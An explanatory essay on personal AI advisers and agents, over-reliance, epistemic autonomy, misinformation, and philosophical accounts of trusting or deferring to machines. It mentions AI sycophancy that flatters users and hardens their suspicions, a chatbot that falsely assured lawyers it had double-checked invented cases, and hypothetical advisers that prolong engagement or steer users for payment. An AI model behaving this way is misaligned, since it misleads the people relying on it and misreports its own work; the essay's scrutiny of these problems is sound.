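# Personal AI advisers, AI misinformation, and people's ability to judge for themselves

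## What personal AI advisers are, and what is feared from them

A personal AI adviser is any chatbot or software agent that a person asks what to believe, value or do. The question may be about a mole on the arm, a quarrel with a brother, a job offer or a ballot measure. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) estimates that more than a billion people now use conversational AI every week. Some of their requests are for this kind of advice. Critics fear that people will follow the advice when they ought to question it, stop going to friends, relatives and mentors, and lose the habit of working things out. They also fear that the same technology, which makes false claims very easy to produce, will spread false beliefs on a large scale.

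### How a language model produces an answer

Nearly every current adviser runs on a language model, an AI system trained on huge amounts of text that answers in ordinary language. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for each token that might come next. Given "The capital of Australia is", it may put most of the probability on "Canberra" and a little on "Sydney". During training, an algorithm compares each prediction with the token that actually came next and adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to make that token more probable. Anything the model has learned about geography is stored in those numbers, mixed with everything else it has learned, rather than in a table of capitals. To write an answer, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and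 repeats the process until the answer ends.

The model is at first trained only to continue documents. Developers then train it further to behave like an assistant. People or other models rate sample answers, and the developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind that get high ratings, which is one reason its answers can lean towards flattery. Many current systems also search the web or generate a long stretch of reasoning before they reply. Both help with accuracy, though the model still generates its reply token by token.

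The United Nations panel points out that language models learn ways of turning one sentence into many related ones while keeping it fluent, and that "producing fluent text is easier than producing factual text". A sentence with the wrong dose of a medicine has the same grammar and assured tone as a sentence with the right one. Confident false statements like this are usually called *hallucinations*. Better models make fewer of them, but the benefit is limited because a reader who meets one error in fifty answers gets very little practice at spotting errors.

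Fluent text also gives the impression that someone is speaking, because words usually come from people. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) call this older idea, the ELIZA effect, *linguistic pareidolia*, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They warn that knowing one is dealing with software may not be enough to stop it.

ELIZA was a rule-based program that held typed conversations. As Joseph Weizenbaum explained in *ELIZA* (1966), it looked for keywords and rearranged the user's sentence around them, so that any sentence beginning "I am" could be turned into a question beginning "How long have you been". Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can ask to hear about boats and the patient will still assume that he understands what they are. According to a 1967 account reproduced in the Eliza Archaeology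 project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), his secretary, who had watched him work on the program, typed a few sentences to it and then asked him to leave the room. By 1976 Weizenbaum had become a critic, with an objection that would apply even to a machine that was never wrong. He granted that computers might sometimes reach correct psychiatric or judicial decisions, but argued that people ought not to give them such tasks, because the decisions would always rest "on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in *The Limits of Computation*).

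### Chatbots, companions and agents

A chatbot such as ChatGPT replies when a user sends it a message. An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for a continuing personal relationship. It may have a name, a personality and a record of past conversations. Companion apps have tens of millions of users, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's digest of an international expert report.

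An AI agent can act on its user's behalf. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) explains that a chatbot can help draft a reply to a colleague's email, while an agent can in theory receive the email, work out a suitable answer and send it. Muse, which Meta launched for adults in the United States on 8 September 2026, can open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate for its user. People can reach it through WhatsApp, where many already talk to their friends. Meta's *Introducing Muse* describes it as "learning from conversations" with each person. In an essay the month before the launch, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised everyone an agent that would work around the clock to improve their relationships, health, career and finances.

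OpenAI's rival product, Dots, came out the same month for subscribers paying $100 a month. On 2 December the company opened it to those paying $20, and to users in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). What a dot can do depends on which accounts its user connects. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives everyday examples. One dot finds that a television bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Another keeps watch for flats that fit a budget.

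In the flat-hunting case, the advice arrives unasked. Someone who asks a chatbot a question has at least framed it, but someone who reads an agent's shortlist chooses among the flats on it and never sees the ones the agent left out. *Approve* buttons help only if people look before they press them. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns that an agent that solves problems before its user has put them into words could also weaken curiosity, the act of noticing a gap in one's own knowledge.

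In practice the categories run together. Dots sits inside ChatGPT, and a person can confide in the same program that books the dentist.

### Some terms

Reliance means acting or believing based on a source's output, regardless of how one feels about the source. A commuter who leaves home at 8:10 because the timetable lists a bus at 8:15 relies on the timetable. Trust is an attitude that involves more than expecting a source to perform, though philosophers disagree about what else it involves. If the bus doesn't come, the commuter is annoyed, but if his sister promised him a lift and doesn't come, he may feel that she let him down, which is a sign that he trusted her. People can also rely on a source they don't trust. For example, someone who calls chatbots untrustworthy may still paste a chatbot's answer into an email.

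Over-reliance means following a source when it is wrong and one could have done better without it. A tenant over-relies if she has read her lease and knows it requires two months' notice, but gives one month because of a chatbot's answer. A tourist who reads no Japanese and orders the wrong dish because of a faulty translation has not over-relied, since he could not have done better without it. Researchers often call the underlying tendency *automation bias*.

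Calibration is the match between how far people rely on a source and how often it is right. A home cook who accepts a chatbot's suggestions on seasoning but looks up canning times in a tested guide is well calibrated if the chatbot is good at seasoning and poor at canning times. People can rely on a source too little as well as too much. Suppose an adviser is right on 90 questions out of 100, a person alone would be right on 70, and their errors are independent. If she always follows the adviser, she gains 27 questions that she would have missed alone and loses 7, through over-reliance, that she would have got right. Telling her to think for herself more often is good advice only if she has some way of guessing which 7 they are.

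Epistemic dependence is believing something on another's word without being able to check it oneself, as when a patient accepts a pharmacist's assurance that two pills are safe together. Everyone relies on it in daily life. Epistemic autonomy is a person's capacity to form, check and revise beliefs for reasons they understand as their own, and it comes in degrees. If two voters ask a chatbot about a bond measure and both end up against it, the one who can give the reasons and name a fact that would change her mind has more autonomy than the one who can only repeat the answer. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) makes a similar distinction between *assisted* offloading, where the system offers reasons and comparisons that the user works through, and *automated* offloading, where the user takes much less part in forming the belief.

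Even accurate AI advice raises a worry about autonomy. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a finished answer showing no doubt or evidence makes readers passive even when it is correct, because they stop asking what the evidence supports and ask what sounds right. Encyclopaedia articles also give finished answers, which weakens the argument somewhat, but they don't advise people on personal decisions such as whether to leave a husband.

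Cognitive offloading is handing a mental task to an external aid, such as writing a shopping list instead of memorizing it. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026) describes how offloading frees mental resources for other things but can also remove the effort on which learning depends.

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user more than is warranted. For example, it might praise a man's courage when he pastes in a furious resignation letter. Displacement is consulting an AI system instead of a friend, relative, mentor or professional. If a trainee asks a chatbot how to handle a hostile manager, that counts as displacement only if she would otherwise have asked a person, such as a colleague. If she would have asked no one, the chatbot gives her a conversation she would not have had, without replacing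 another.

Misinformation is false or misleading claims, whether or not anyone intends to deceive, and disinformation is the deliberate kind. For example, someone who passes on a chatbot's mistaken opening hours for a polling station spreads misinformation, while a campaign that invents the hours to keep people at home spreads disinformation. Usage varies. *New sources of inaccuracy* uses "misinformation" for anything that contradicts the best available evidence, whatever the cause, while *The AI risk repository* (2024), a catalogue of risks from AI, uses it only for unintentional cases.

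### What would make each fear true

People often take a chatbot's advice, but this proves little about whether they follow it uncritically, because the advice may be good. Showing that they do requires cases where the advice was wrong and people followed it even though they had the means to do better. It also takes a comparison with other sources, because people follow bad advice from relatives and from the first page of search results too. If people miss a chatbot's errors no more often than a relative's, the problem is with advice in general.

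The fear about confidants and habits combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that people who take up an AI adviser turn to other people less than they would have without it. Counting the lonely people who talk to chatbots cannot settle this, since loneliness may be why they started. The second is that people who have used AI for some time do worse without it than similar people who never had it, and that the loss lasts. The lost skill should also matter. Few people regret being unable to take a square root by hand, but losing the ability to notice that a plan is bad would be serious.

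AI can spread false beliefs at scale only if four conditions hold. AI systems must produce false claims or help people produce them, the claims must reach an audience, the audience must believe them, and people must end up with more false beliefs than they would have held otherwise. The last condition can fail even if AI produces many fake articles, because there was already more false material than anyone could read, and unread articles don't change anyone's beliefs. A chatbot in private conversation is different because its users have chosen to ask it questions.

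### Persuasion, offloading and feedback loops

These fears are about outcomes. As for causes, *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) names three mechanisms by which AI could damage a society's ability to form accurate beliefs and reason well.

One is persuasion and manipulation. It includes deliberate misuse, such as political manipulation or radicalisation, and also unintended harm, under which they place sycophancy. A flattering system doesn't persuade the user of anything new, but it can strengthen what the user already believes. Someone with a half-formed suspicion about a neighbour may well become certain of it if the system agrees every evening.

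Another fear is cognitive offloading. Yang and colleagues argue that AI allows a different kind of offloading from earlier technologies. A calculator takes over one step of a task while the user keeps the task's purpose in mind, but a chatbot can also take over weighing the reasons and judging whether its own answer is any good.

The remaining mechanism is feedback loops, both between people and AI systems and among AI systems. A person asks a chatbot a question and posts the answer online. Developers train the next model partly on web text, including that answer, and the next person who asks gets a similar response. Yang and colleagues think such loops narrow the range of ideas that people and AI systems draw on, and they expect this to produce more sameness and possibly fragmentation later. *The AI risk repository* emphasizes fragmentation, in which systems tailor content to each user until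 groups no longer share an understanding of what is true. Evidence of sameness would not show that fragmentation is happening, and the two would call for different remedies.

Yang and colleagues think the mechanisms probably strengthen one another. For instance, someone who has stopped checking answers is easier to persuade, and what she then writes may become training text. They also think AI could improve how people reason to an unprecedented degree, though not by default. Displacement has no heading of its own in their scheme, and the place it is given seems to me too narrow, because a friend who laughs at a bad idea is a check on persuasion, lazy thinking and received opinion.

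### Kinds of evidence

No single method can address all of these concerns. Philosophers can work out what would count as a loss of autonomy, or whether it makes sense to trust a machine, but they can't establish by argument how many people have lost autonomy. Short experiments are good for identifying causes because researchers control whether the advice is right, or how flattering it is. But they only record what people do in the next few minutes, so the effects a year later remain unknown. Trials lasting weeks come closer to capturing how habits and friendships with AI form, though some participants drop out and the products change in the meantime. To learn whether people have lost a skill, researchers have to test them without the AI.

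Records of real use cover very large numbers of conversations and show what people ask and how the systems respond. They usually end when the user closes the window, so they seldom show whether the user took the advice. Researchers can ask users in surveys, but the answers depend on memory and honesty. Case reports, some of them about people who came to serious harm, can establish that something happens but not how often.

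Persuasion experiments measure people's beliefs before and after they encounter an AI system's arguments, true or false. The participants are usually volunteers who have agreed to pay attention. Auditors ask chatbots set questions and count the errors, and others count AI-made falsehoods in circulation, but these counts don't measure how many people believe the false claims. Nobody can run an experiment in which a whole society consults the same few systems. Mathematical models can explore that case, but their conclusions are only as reliable as their assumptions about how people learn from machines and from each other.

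## Philosophical arguments about thinking for oneself and deferring to a machine

### The case for deferring

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, starts with things he believes without having the evidence for them: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding, and that relativity physics is correct. He could look into some of these himself, but he doubts that he could ever follow the evidence for relativity because he struggled unsuccessfully with first-year calculus.

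Hardwig argues that it can be rational to believe something on an expert's word. A layperson has good reason to believe a claim if she has good reason to think that an expert has good reasons for it, even if she can't follow his evidence. She does need to know about the expert, for example how he trained and what other experts think of him. If such beliefs were not rational, Hardwig points out, people would become less rational as their society learned more. Experts depend on one another in the same way. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it.

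Hardwig concludes that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". A patient may put objections to her doctor, but only the doctor can judge whether they are any good. Even if her doctors disagree, she shouldn't read up a little and diagnose herself. She may refuse to defer if she has grounds to think a doctor is lying, has a stake in the answer or is covering for colleagues.

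Linda Zagzebski went further in a 2012 book. According to Baril's review, *Epistemic Authority*, her *preemption thesis* holds that an authority's belief in a claim, p, gives me a reason that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p". A source is an authority for someone if she conscientiously judges that beliefs she takes from it will stand up to her own reflection better than beliefs she works out herself. Thermometers and satellite navigation can qualify, since a source can meet this test whether or not it makes sense to trust it as one trusts a person. This makes the account easier to apply to AI than Hardwig's, in which the chain of experts has to end with somebody who has the evidence, and it is debatable whether a language model has evidence for anything.

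Some arithmetic shows why deferring is attractive. Suppose that on a certain kind of yes-or-no question a person is right 60% of the time and her adviser 85%, and that their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, both are right on 51 and both are wrong on 6. On the 43 where they disagree, she is right on 9 (60% of the 15 that the adviser gets wrong) and the adviser on 34. So when they disagree she is right only about 21% of the time, even though her reasons may have seemed good to her each time.

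She should overrule the adviser only on questions where her own chance of being right is above 85%, and there may be some. Suppose she is right 95% of the time on 20 of the 100 questions, perhaps those about her own family, and barely better than chance on the other 80. Her average is still 60%. If she keeps her own answers on the 20 and takes the adviser's on the rest, she gets 87 right, only two more than if she always defers.

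But the same numbers count against full preemption. When she and the adviser agree, their answer is right about 89% of the time, and when they disagree, the adviser's is right about 79% of the time. If she disregards her own opinion, she will be 85% confident in both cases. She would give the same answers either way, but the difference in confidence could matter to someone who wants to be at least 80% sure before agreeing to an operation. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) also finds that preemption gives bad results when a person and an authority already share a belief. A defender can reply that people who keep considering their own reasons usually give them too much weight, a psychological claim that may well be true.

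### When the machine beats the doctor

Hardwig wants patients to defer to doctors, but Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, outperformed doctors in a study that Microsoft researchers published in *Science* in October 2026. The system chooses questions about the patient's history, then tests to order, and revises its working diagnosis as the results come in, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). The researchers tested it on simulations of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of them, while physicians reached it in 36% with textbooks and online references and in 22% without, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

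*AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) criticized an earlier version of the research because the physicians had no textbooks or colleagues to consult. The new figures partly address this criticism, since references helped the physicians but left most of the gap. The comparison still leaves out specialist teams, to whom a general physician would refer many of these patients. The simulations also had no patients who could recover or get worse. Microsoft is planning a hospital study.

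This is good evidence for deciding when to defer on one task, naming a disease from a case file. Whether an 80-year-old should have the operation that the diagnosis points to depends on what she would put up with for another two years of life, and the 83% doesn't help answer that. *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023) warns that when philosophers describe experts as laypeople's cognitive superiors, readers can take it to mean that minds have a natural ranking. It is easy to make a similar mistake with AI, because people can use the same chat window to ask about a rash and about their marriage.

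### The argument from autonomy

Critics of deference can grant all of this and still object. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People ought to settle important questions by using their own understanding.
2. Someone who takes an answer from an AI system gets at best a true belief without understanding, and understanding is worth more.
3. She also needs to be able to recognize a bad adviser, and deferring leaves her unable to.
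4. So habitual deference to AI damages her autonomy, even when the answers are right.

The demand that people use their own understanding comes from Immanuel Kant. In a 1784 essay on enlightenment, he complained that people found it convenient to have a book understand for them, a pastor act as their conscience and a doctor decide their diet. A personal AI adviser combines all three roles. Hardwig calls the ideal of thinking for oneself romantic, because anyone who pursued it on every subject would end up with crude and untested beliefs. But Kant was complaining about people who could use their own understanding and were too lazy or timid to do so. A patient who takes a pharmacist's word about two drugs is neither lazy nor timid. On this reading, the demand still holds in a narrower form: people shouldn't defer on matters that they could judge well themselves and that are important for them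 to judge.

Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026), in *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, also begin with Kant and reject *epistemic egoism*, the view that a person should rely on her own faculties and treat other people's word with suspicion. An extreme egoist takes nothing on another's word. For Bracker and van Woudenberg, autonomy typically involves working things out oneself, trusting others for good reason, forming beliefs in ways that don't bypass one's own abilities, and believing conscientiously, each of which comes in degrees. A nine-year-old who uses the writing tool Grammarly has very little autonomy in what she writes with it, while a professional editor who uses it keeps a great deal.

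Both Agneses may click on the same suggestion, but the difference seems to be that the editor could have turned it down. An editor who is behind schedule and accepts all 200 suggestions unread is a less clear case. She has the ability to judge them but isn't using it, and after a year of this she may have less of it than she thinks. Bracker and van Woudenberg call something like this "autonomy self-deception", in which people go on believing in their own competence while they become dependent.

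A person can know something without understanding it, and Hardwig gives an extreme example. If an eminent physicist tells him that a quark is a fundamental particle, he has an excellent source for a sentence he doesn't understand. Understanding helps people with cases that nobody mentioned to them. A cook may know only that she must boil kidney beans for ten minutes. If she also knows that boiling destroys a toxin in them, she can work out that a slow cooker on a low setting may not be safe.

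People who consult AI need not go without understanding, since they can ask it why. Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, wants developers to build systems that lead people through questions, as Socrates did, instead of steering them to a choice. He thinks it would be a mistake to refuse AI help altogether, because people who do may become ineffective as life gets more complicated, especially if they compete with others who use it. But he thinks people who let AI frame all their choices risk what he calls, borrowing a phrase, "autocomplete for life". His proposal suits someone choosing a career better than someone with chest pains, who wants an answer. An explanation may also produce only the feeling of understanding. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* describes a hypothetical philosophy student who gets a chatbot to explain Kant, repeats its arguments as her own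 and gradually loses confidence that she could construct one herself.

The premise about bad advisers is the strongest of the three. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) compares AI with other tools. Anyone can see when a shovel is broken, and radiologists learn to notice when a patient in an MRI scanner has stopped holding his breath, which would spoil the image. An AI system's wrong answers usually come without such a sign, so its users may know how often it is right without knowing which answers are right.

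Much of this applies to human experts too. Hardwig admits that his questions would expose only the more obvious quacks, and that he can check one doctor only by asking others. But doctors can lose their licences, and their colleagues may speak up about them. A user can also judge a chatbot by some of Hardwig's grounds for refusing to defer, even if she knows no medicine. A company may profit if its customers come back every evening, and if a chatbot praises every plan, she has reason to discount its praise. To use such checks, she has to keep some of her own judgment. If she had replaced all her reasons with the adviser's word, an instruction to swallow forty tablets at breakfast would look no worse to her than any other.

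### Delegating an inquiry and handing over a belief

People can use an adviser without giving up the decision. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* distinguishes *delegation* from *belief offloading*. In delegation, a person asks a system to collect the arguments about a policy and then makes up her own mind. In belief offloading, she endorses a claim mainly because the system endorsed it, or keeps believing it only as long as the system keeps affirming it.

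The paper gives three conditions for offloading: a person adopts a belief at least partly because of how the system framed or recommended it, she reasons or acts on it, and the belief lasts and guides what she does later in other situations. In one example, a user asks for help wording a complaint to her partner. Leaving the wording to the system is ordinary cognitive offloading. But the reply also describes the partner's behaviour as inconsiderate, and she starts an argument because of that description. From then on, she treats "he doesn't respect me" as a settled fact.

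The boundary is less sharp than the definition suggests. The paper presents all three conditions as necessary, but then allows that a case may qualify before the belief has lasted. A pupil who learns from a good teacher that the earth orbits the sun, uses it in an essay and remembers it for life would also seem to meet the conditions. The paper tries to exclude teachers by arguing that an AI system generates or frames a claim instead of passing on a belief held elsewhere, but teachers constantly frame claims too. The pupil differs from the offloader because she could give reasons for her belief if someone asked.

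Zagzebski recommends endorsing a claim because the source endorsed it, if the source is a real authority. So calling something belief offloading doesn't show that it is a mistake. That depends on the adviser's record on that kind of question and on whether the person needs reasons of her own. Delegation isn't always safe either, because someone who makes up her own mind from a system's list of arguments, like the flat-hunter with an agent's shortlist, can't weigh what the system left out.

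### Lost skills and extended minds

Defenders of AI advice can point out that people have given up many skills without regret. Ships' officers used to navigate by measuring the height of stars with a sextant, and few passengers mind that they now use satellites. Buijsman and colleagues accept this argument for coding and mental arithmetic. A programmer who can no longer write code unaided may have lost nothing important if she produces better code with an assistant. But they regard losing control over one's decisions and values as much more serious.

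Celestial navigation is a good example partly because it does one narrow job. A navy has reason to keep some officers in practice, since an enemy can jam satellite signals. But a captain who has forgotten how to use a sextant can still choose a port and notice when there is a coastline where the screen shows open sea. Weighing reasons is different because people use it to decide which tools to rely on, and for what. Someone who lost that habit would have trouble noticing. Whether people who use AI are losing it is a question for experiments.

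A more radical reply is that there is no deference to worry about. In a 1998 paper, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who uses a notebook to write down what he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, much as someone else would recall it. They argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind, and that he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked. If a personal AI could be part of someone's mind in the same way, she would be thinking for herself when she consulted it.

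Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) defend a version of this idea in *AI as Part of Self*. They note that writing, numbers and computers often led people to reorganize and specialize their mental work without making them worse at thinking. But, like Yang and colleagues, they think generative AI goes further than earlier tools because it also explains and weighs ideas. They think the danger comes from handing over this work without any structure, such as a requirement that the system justify its answers and signal its uncertainty.

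Otto's notebook differs from a chatbot in other ways. He wrote the entries himself, after accepting each of them as true, and no company can revise them. He also automatically believes whatever he reads there. Clark and Chalmers counted that as a reason to treat the notebook as part of him, but the same trust in a source that composes new claims every day could fairly be called over-reliance. Counting the chatbot as part of the user's mind therefore doesn't remove the problem, because people can fail to examine their own thoughts, and some of those thoughts would now come from a company.

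### Moral and personal questions

Suppose a woman asks an AI adviser how much ibuprofen an adult can take in a day, and follows the answer. Few people would object if the answer was correct. Suppose she then asks whether she should leave her partner, and follows that answer too. Many people would be uneasy, even if her decision turned out well.

Part of the explanation is that nobody knows how good the adviser is. Researchers can test doses in trials, but she will never find out how the next ten years with her partner would have gone, so there is no figure like the 85% above. The system also has only her account, which she may have typed while crying. A good enough adviser could in principle remove these doubts about accuracy.

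Other reasons to think for oneself would remain even if the adviser were never wrong. Baril suggests that an important part of living well is understanding one's reasons on moral and religious matters and reaching one's beliefs through that understanding. If so, working such matters out for themselves may serve some people best by Zagzebski's own test. The woman will also have to explain herself to her partner, who could fairly object that "it told me to" is no reason for ending nine years together. Whether the relationship is worth saving also depends partly on whether she is willing to commit to saving it, and no adviser can find that out before she decides.

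*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* leaves open whether anyone can hand over a moral commitment to an AI. A man who stops lying to his customers because a chatbot told him lying was wrong has learned a rule, but if he doesn't understand why deceiving people is wrong, he may still mislead them with technically true statements.

There are also good arguments for deferring to others on moral questions. People have long taken moral advice from grandmothers and priests, and Zagzebski extends her account to moral and religious authorities. Sometimes a person has reason to distrust her own view. If the woman's partner has spent years telling her that she imagines things, she may be right to trust her sister's judgment over her own. Many moral questions also contain factual ones, and she can defer to a lawyer about custody of the children without deferring to anyone about whether to leave.

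Moral deference is hardest to oppose when someone else is being harmed. A father might humiliate his son at dinner and be unable to see it. If a chatbot tells him to stop and he does, the boy is better off that evening, even if the father doesn't understand why. If the father insisted on working it out for himself first, the boy would suffer in the meantime. Weizenbaum's view that people shouldn't hand certain judgments to computers, even accurate ones, seems less appealing in this case. This suggests that deference is easier to defend when it stops someone from wronging others than when it settles how that person should live. Leaving a partner involves both, which may be why people disagree about it.

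### A calculator, a dose, a verdict and a love letter

A shopkeeper uses a calculator to find 17.5% of £2,340 and gets £409.50. Hardwig and Zagzebski would both approve of her relying on it. On Bracker and van Woudenberg's account, she keeps a high degree of autonomy as long as she knows what a percentage is and would notice the error if the display showed £4,095. A child who used the calculator without having learned percentages would be closer to the younger Agnes. The shopkeeper's answer hardly counts as a belief in the sense relevant to *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, because she has no personal investment in it.

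A parent's own hunch about how much liquid paracetamol to give a feverish toddler is worth almost nothing, so preemption, in which a source's word replaces one's own judgment, fits well. The parent still has to choose the source. A chatbot may be right nearly every time, but its rare errors are hard to spot, and the manufacturer's leaflet is in the box. A parent who follows the leaflet or calls a pharmacist defers just as completely and has better grounds for doing so. Bracker and van Woudenberg count trusting others for good reason among the features of autonomy, so she needn't feel that she has given up any of hers. Kant's complaint doesn't apply to her either, because she could not have judged the dose well by herself.

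It does apply to a man who asks an AI adviser whether he would be wrong to stop lending money to his brother. He knows his brother, their history and what the money is for, and he can think about the question himself. If he asks for the best case for one more loan, and for what his brother might say about the last one, he is delegating. If he reads "You don't owe him anything", stops the loans and repeats the sentence to relatives, he has offloaded the belief. The verdict may still be correct, but he can't point to a record of correct verdicts to justify replacing his own reasons, and if his brother loses his job, he will have to ask again.

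The love letter fits least well, because there may be no claim on which the machine could be more accurate than the sender. A reader takes a love letter as evidence of the sender's feelings and effort. If a chatbot wrote it from the prompt "romantic, two paragraphs, mention Lisbon", it is poor evidence of either, however good the prose. People who couldn't write used to dictate such letters to scribes, but that is no reason to think less of them, since the feelings and often the words were their own. A chatbot's letter can also change what the sender believes about his own feelings. If he reads in the draft that he has loved her since their ferry trip, he may sign it because he likes the line and later remember it as true.

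## Whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

Many philosophers think people are mistaken when they say, as they often do, that they trust a chatbot. These philosophers usually start from the distinction between trust and reliance in Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). For Baier, to trust someone is to depend on her good will, and so to give her a chance to do harm without expecting her to take it. A friend who lies about where she was last night can betray that trust. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, by contrast, used him as a clock because his habits were so regular. If he had slept in one day, Baier writes, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were relying on his habits and not on his good will.

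Most later philosophers have dropped the emphasis on good will. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022) recounts some of the alternatives. Onora O'Neill pointed out that a patient may trust a doctor's professionalism without expecting any good will from her. For Karen Jones, a trustworthy person treats the fact that others are counting on her as a reason to do what they're counting on her to do. For Katherine Hawley, trusting people means relying on them to keep a commitment. All these accounts require the trusted party to be someone who can have motives or make commitments. If a chatbot can do neither, it can't betray anyone, even if its wrong answer about a visa deadline makes a user miss her flight.

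Ordinary speakers talk about trusting AI, not just relying on it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) cites a study whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". The paper distinguishes *performance trust*, the expectation that a system will work, from *moral trust*, the belief that it is sincere and means well. People can have moral trust in something that has no morals, which worries the philosophers.

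### Trusting a tool

Nguyen thinks there is another kind of trust, which doesn't require the trusted thing to have a mind. To trust something in this sense is to rely on it without stopping to ask whether it will fail. A beginning rock climber may know that modern ropes don't break, but still be unable to stop worrying while she hangs from one. She relies on the rope but doesn't yet trust it. In one training method for building this trust, climbers repeatedly jump off just above their last anchor point until falling bores them.

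Nguyen is annoyed if a bookshelf collapses, but he reacts more sharply if his car's steering fails or the files on his computer get rearranged, because those things had become part of how he thinks and acts. He compares this reaction to feeling betrayed by one's own memory. Someone who consults a chatbot thirty times a day could feel betrayed in the same way when it fails, without believing that it meant to harm her.

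He doesn't recommend this attitude towards everything. People have to leave most things unquestioned because they have limited time and attention, but he calls those who trust any new technology too eagerly "technologically gullible". Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots* (2025), is stricter and thinks people should believe a chatbot only after reflection. The climber's case supports Magnus. Each fall tests whether her rope will hold, which is what she needs to know, and she will be using the same rope tomorrow. But a hundred good recipes from a chatbot don't test its answer about a lease, and the company may replace the model overnight.

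Another answer is that trust in a chatbot is really trust in its maker. Nguyen discusses a version of this by Sanford Goldberg, who thinks that a person let down by a phone is reproaching the people who designed it. Nguyen objects that makers often can't understand or control what they have made. He also points out that a climber with an old rope wants to know what has happened to that rope, whatever its manufacturer intended. This second objection is weaker for chatbots, because a rope maker's part ends when the rope is sold, but a chatbot company usually runs the software each time someone uses it and can change the chatbot's instructions between questions.

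A company can also make promises. If its chatbot gets a visa deadline wrong through a stray error, the user had a bad tool. But if the company promised neutral advice and the chatbot sends her to an expensive visa agency because the agency paid for the recommendation, the company has betrayed her.

*Making Trust Safe for AI?* (2023) points out that reserving the word "trust" for people also limits their ability to *distrust* machines. If an adviser got every fact right but steered each conversation to keep the user there another half hour, calling it unreliable would not describe what is wrong with it.

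### Who answers for what a chatbot says

Philosophers disagree in a similar way about testimony, by which they mean telling people things in general, not only in court. The Conversation explains one view, the *assurance theory*, with the example of a woman who tells someone that it is raining. According to the theory, she also takes responsibility for its being true. If she was guessing and happened to be right, her listener may still feel let down, because she guaranteed something she didn't know.

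In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue that machines can't vouch for what they say. They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something commits the speaker to defending it and acting accordingly. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but doesn't go to rescue his favourite toy hasn't grasped what he said. Nobody can hold a machine responsible for its words, so Sparrow and Flenady conclude that its output gives no reason to believe anything until a human vouches for it.

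*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* takes the rival view that reliability is enough, so a system needn't understand truth as long as it tracks it. Brandom himself allows something similar for a parrot that squawks "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, as she could from a measuring instrument. Sparrow and Flenady put chatbots in the same class as the parrot. They also accept that a person can vouch for a machine without knowing how it works, and that it may be enough if someone of sound judgment has watched it perform well over time.

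With that concession, the two views usually lead to the same advice, which is to use systems with a good record and be wary of untested ones. They differ more over what is missing when an answer turns out wrong. A good record doesn't provide an apology or compensation. It also doesn't give anyone a motive to check an answer before giving it, as the prospect of blame does for a human adviser.

In 2023 an American judge fined two lawyers for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Magnus recounts that when one of them asked the chatbot whether the cases were real, it answered that it had double-checked and that they were in legal databases, which it could not consult. Nobody was accountable for this apparent assurance, and the lawyers had to answer for the citations themselves.

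In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from its website chatbot. The chatbot had told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after the flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, think an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe things, and must be open to sanction by those it deals with. A model that developers have tuned for correctness may meet the first requirement, but it fails the second. People can still use AI to make assertions by proxy, as when a press officer publishes a statement that a chatbot drafted. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that treating chatbots as proxies doesn't solve the problem, because a statement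 or a promise creates a commitment to a particular listener. When a user asks a chatbot for advice, nobody at the company has read the reply or adopted it. But the tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's reply to Moffatt, whether or not anyone there had read it. Sparrow and Flenady worry about holding people responsible for claims they could not have checked. That worry would be serious for a junior engineer, but much less so for a company that chose to offer the chatbot to its customers.

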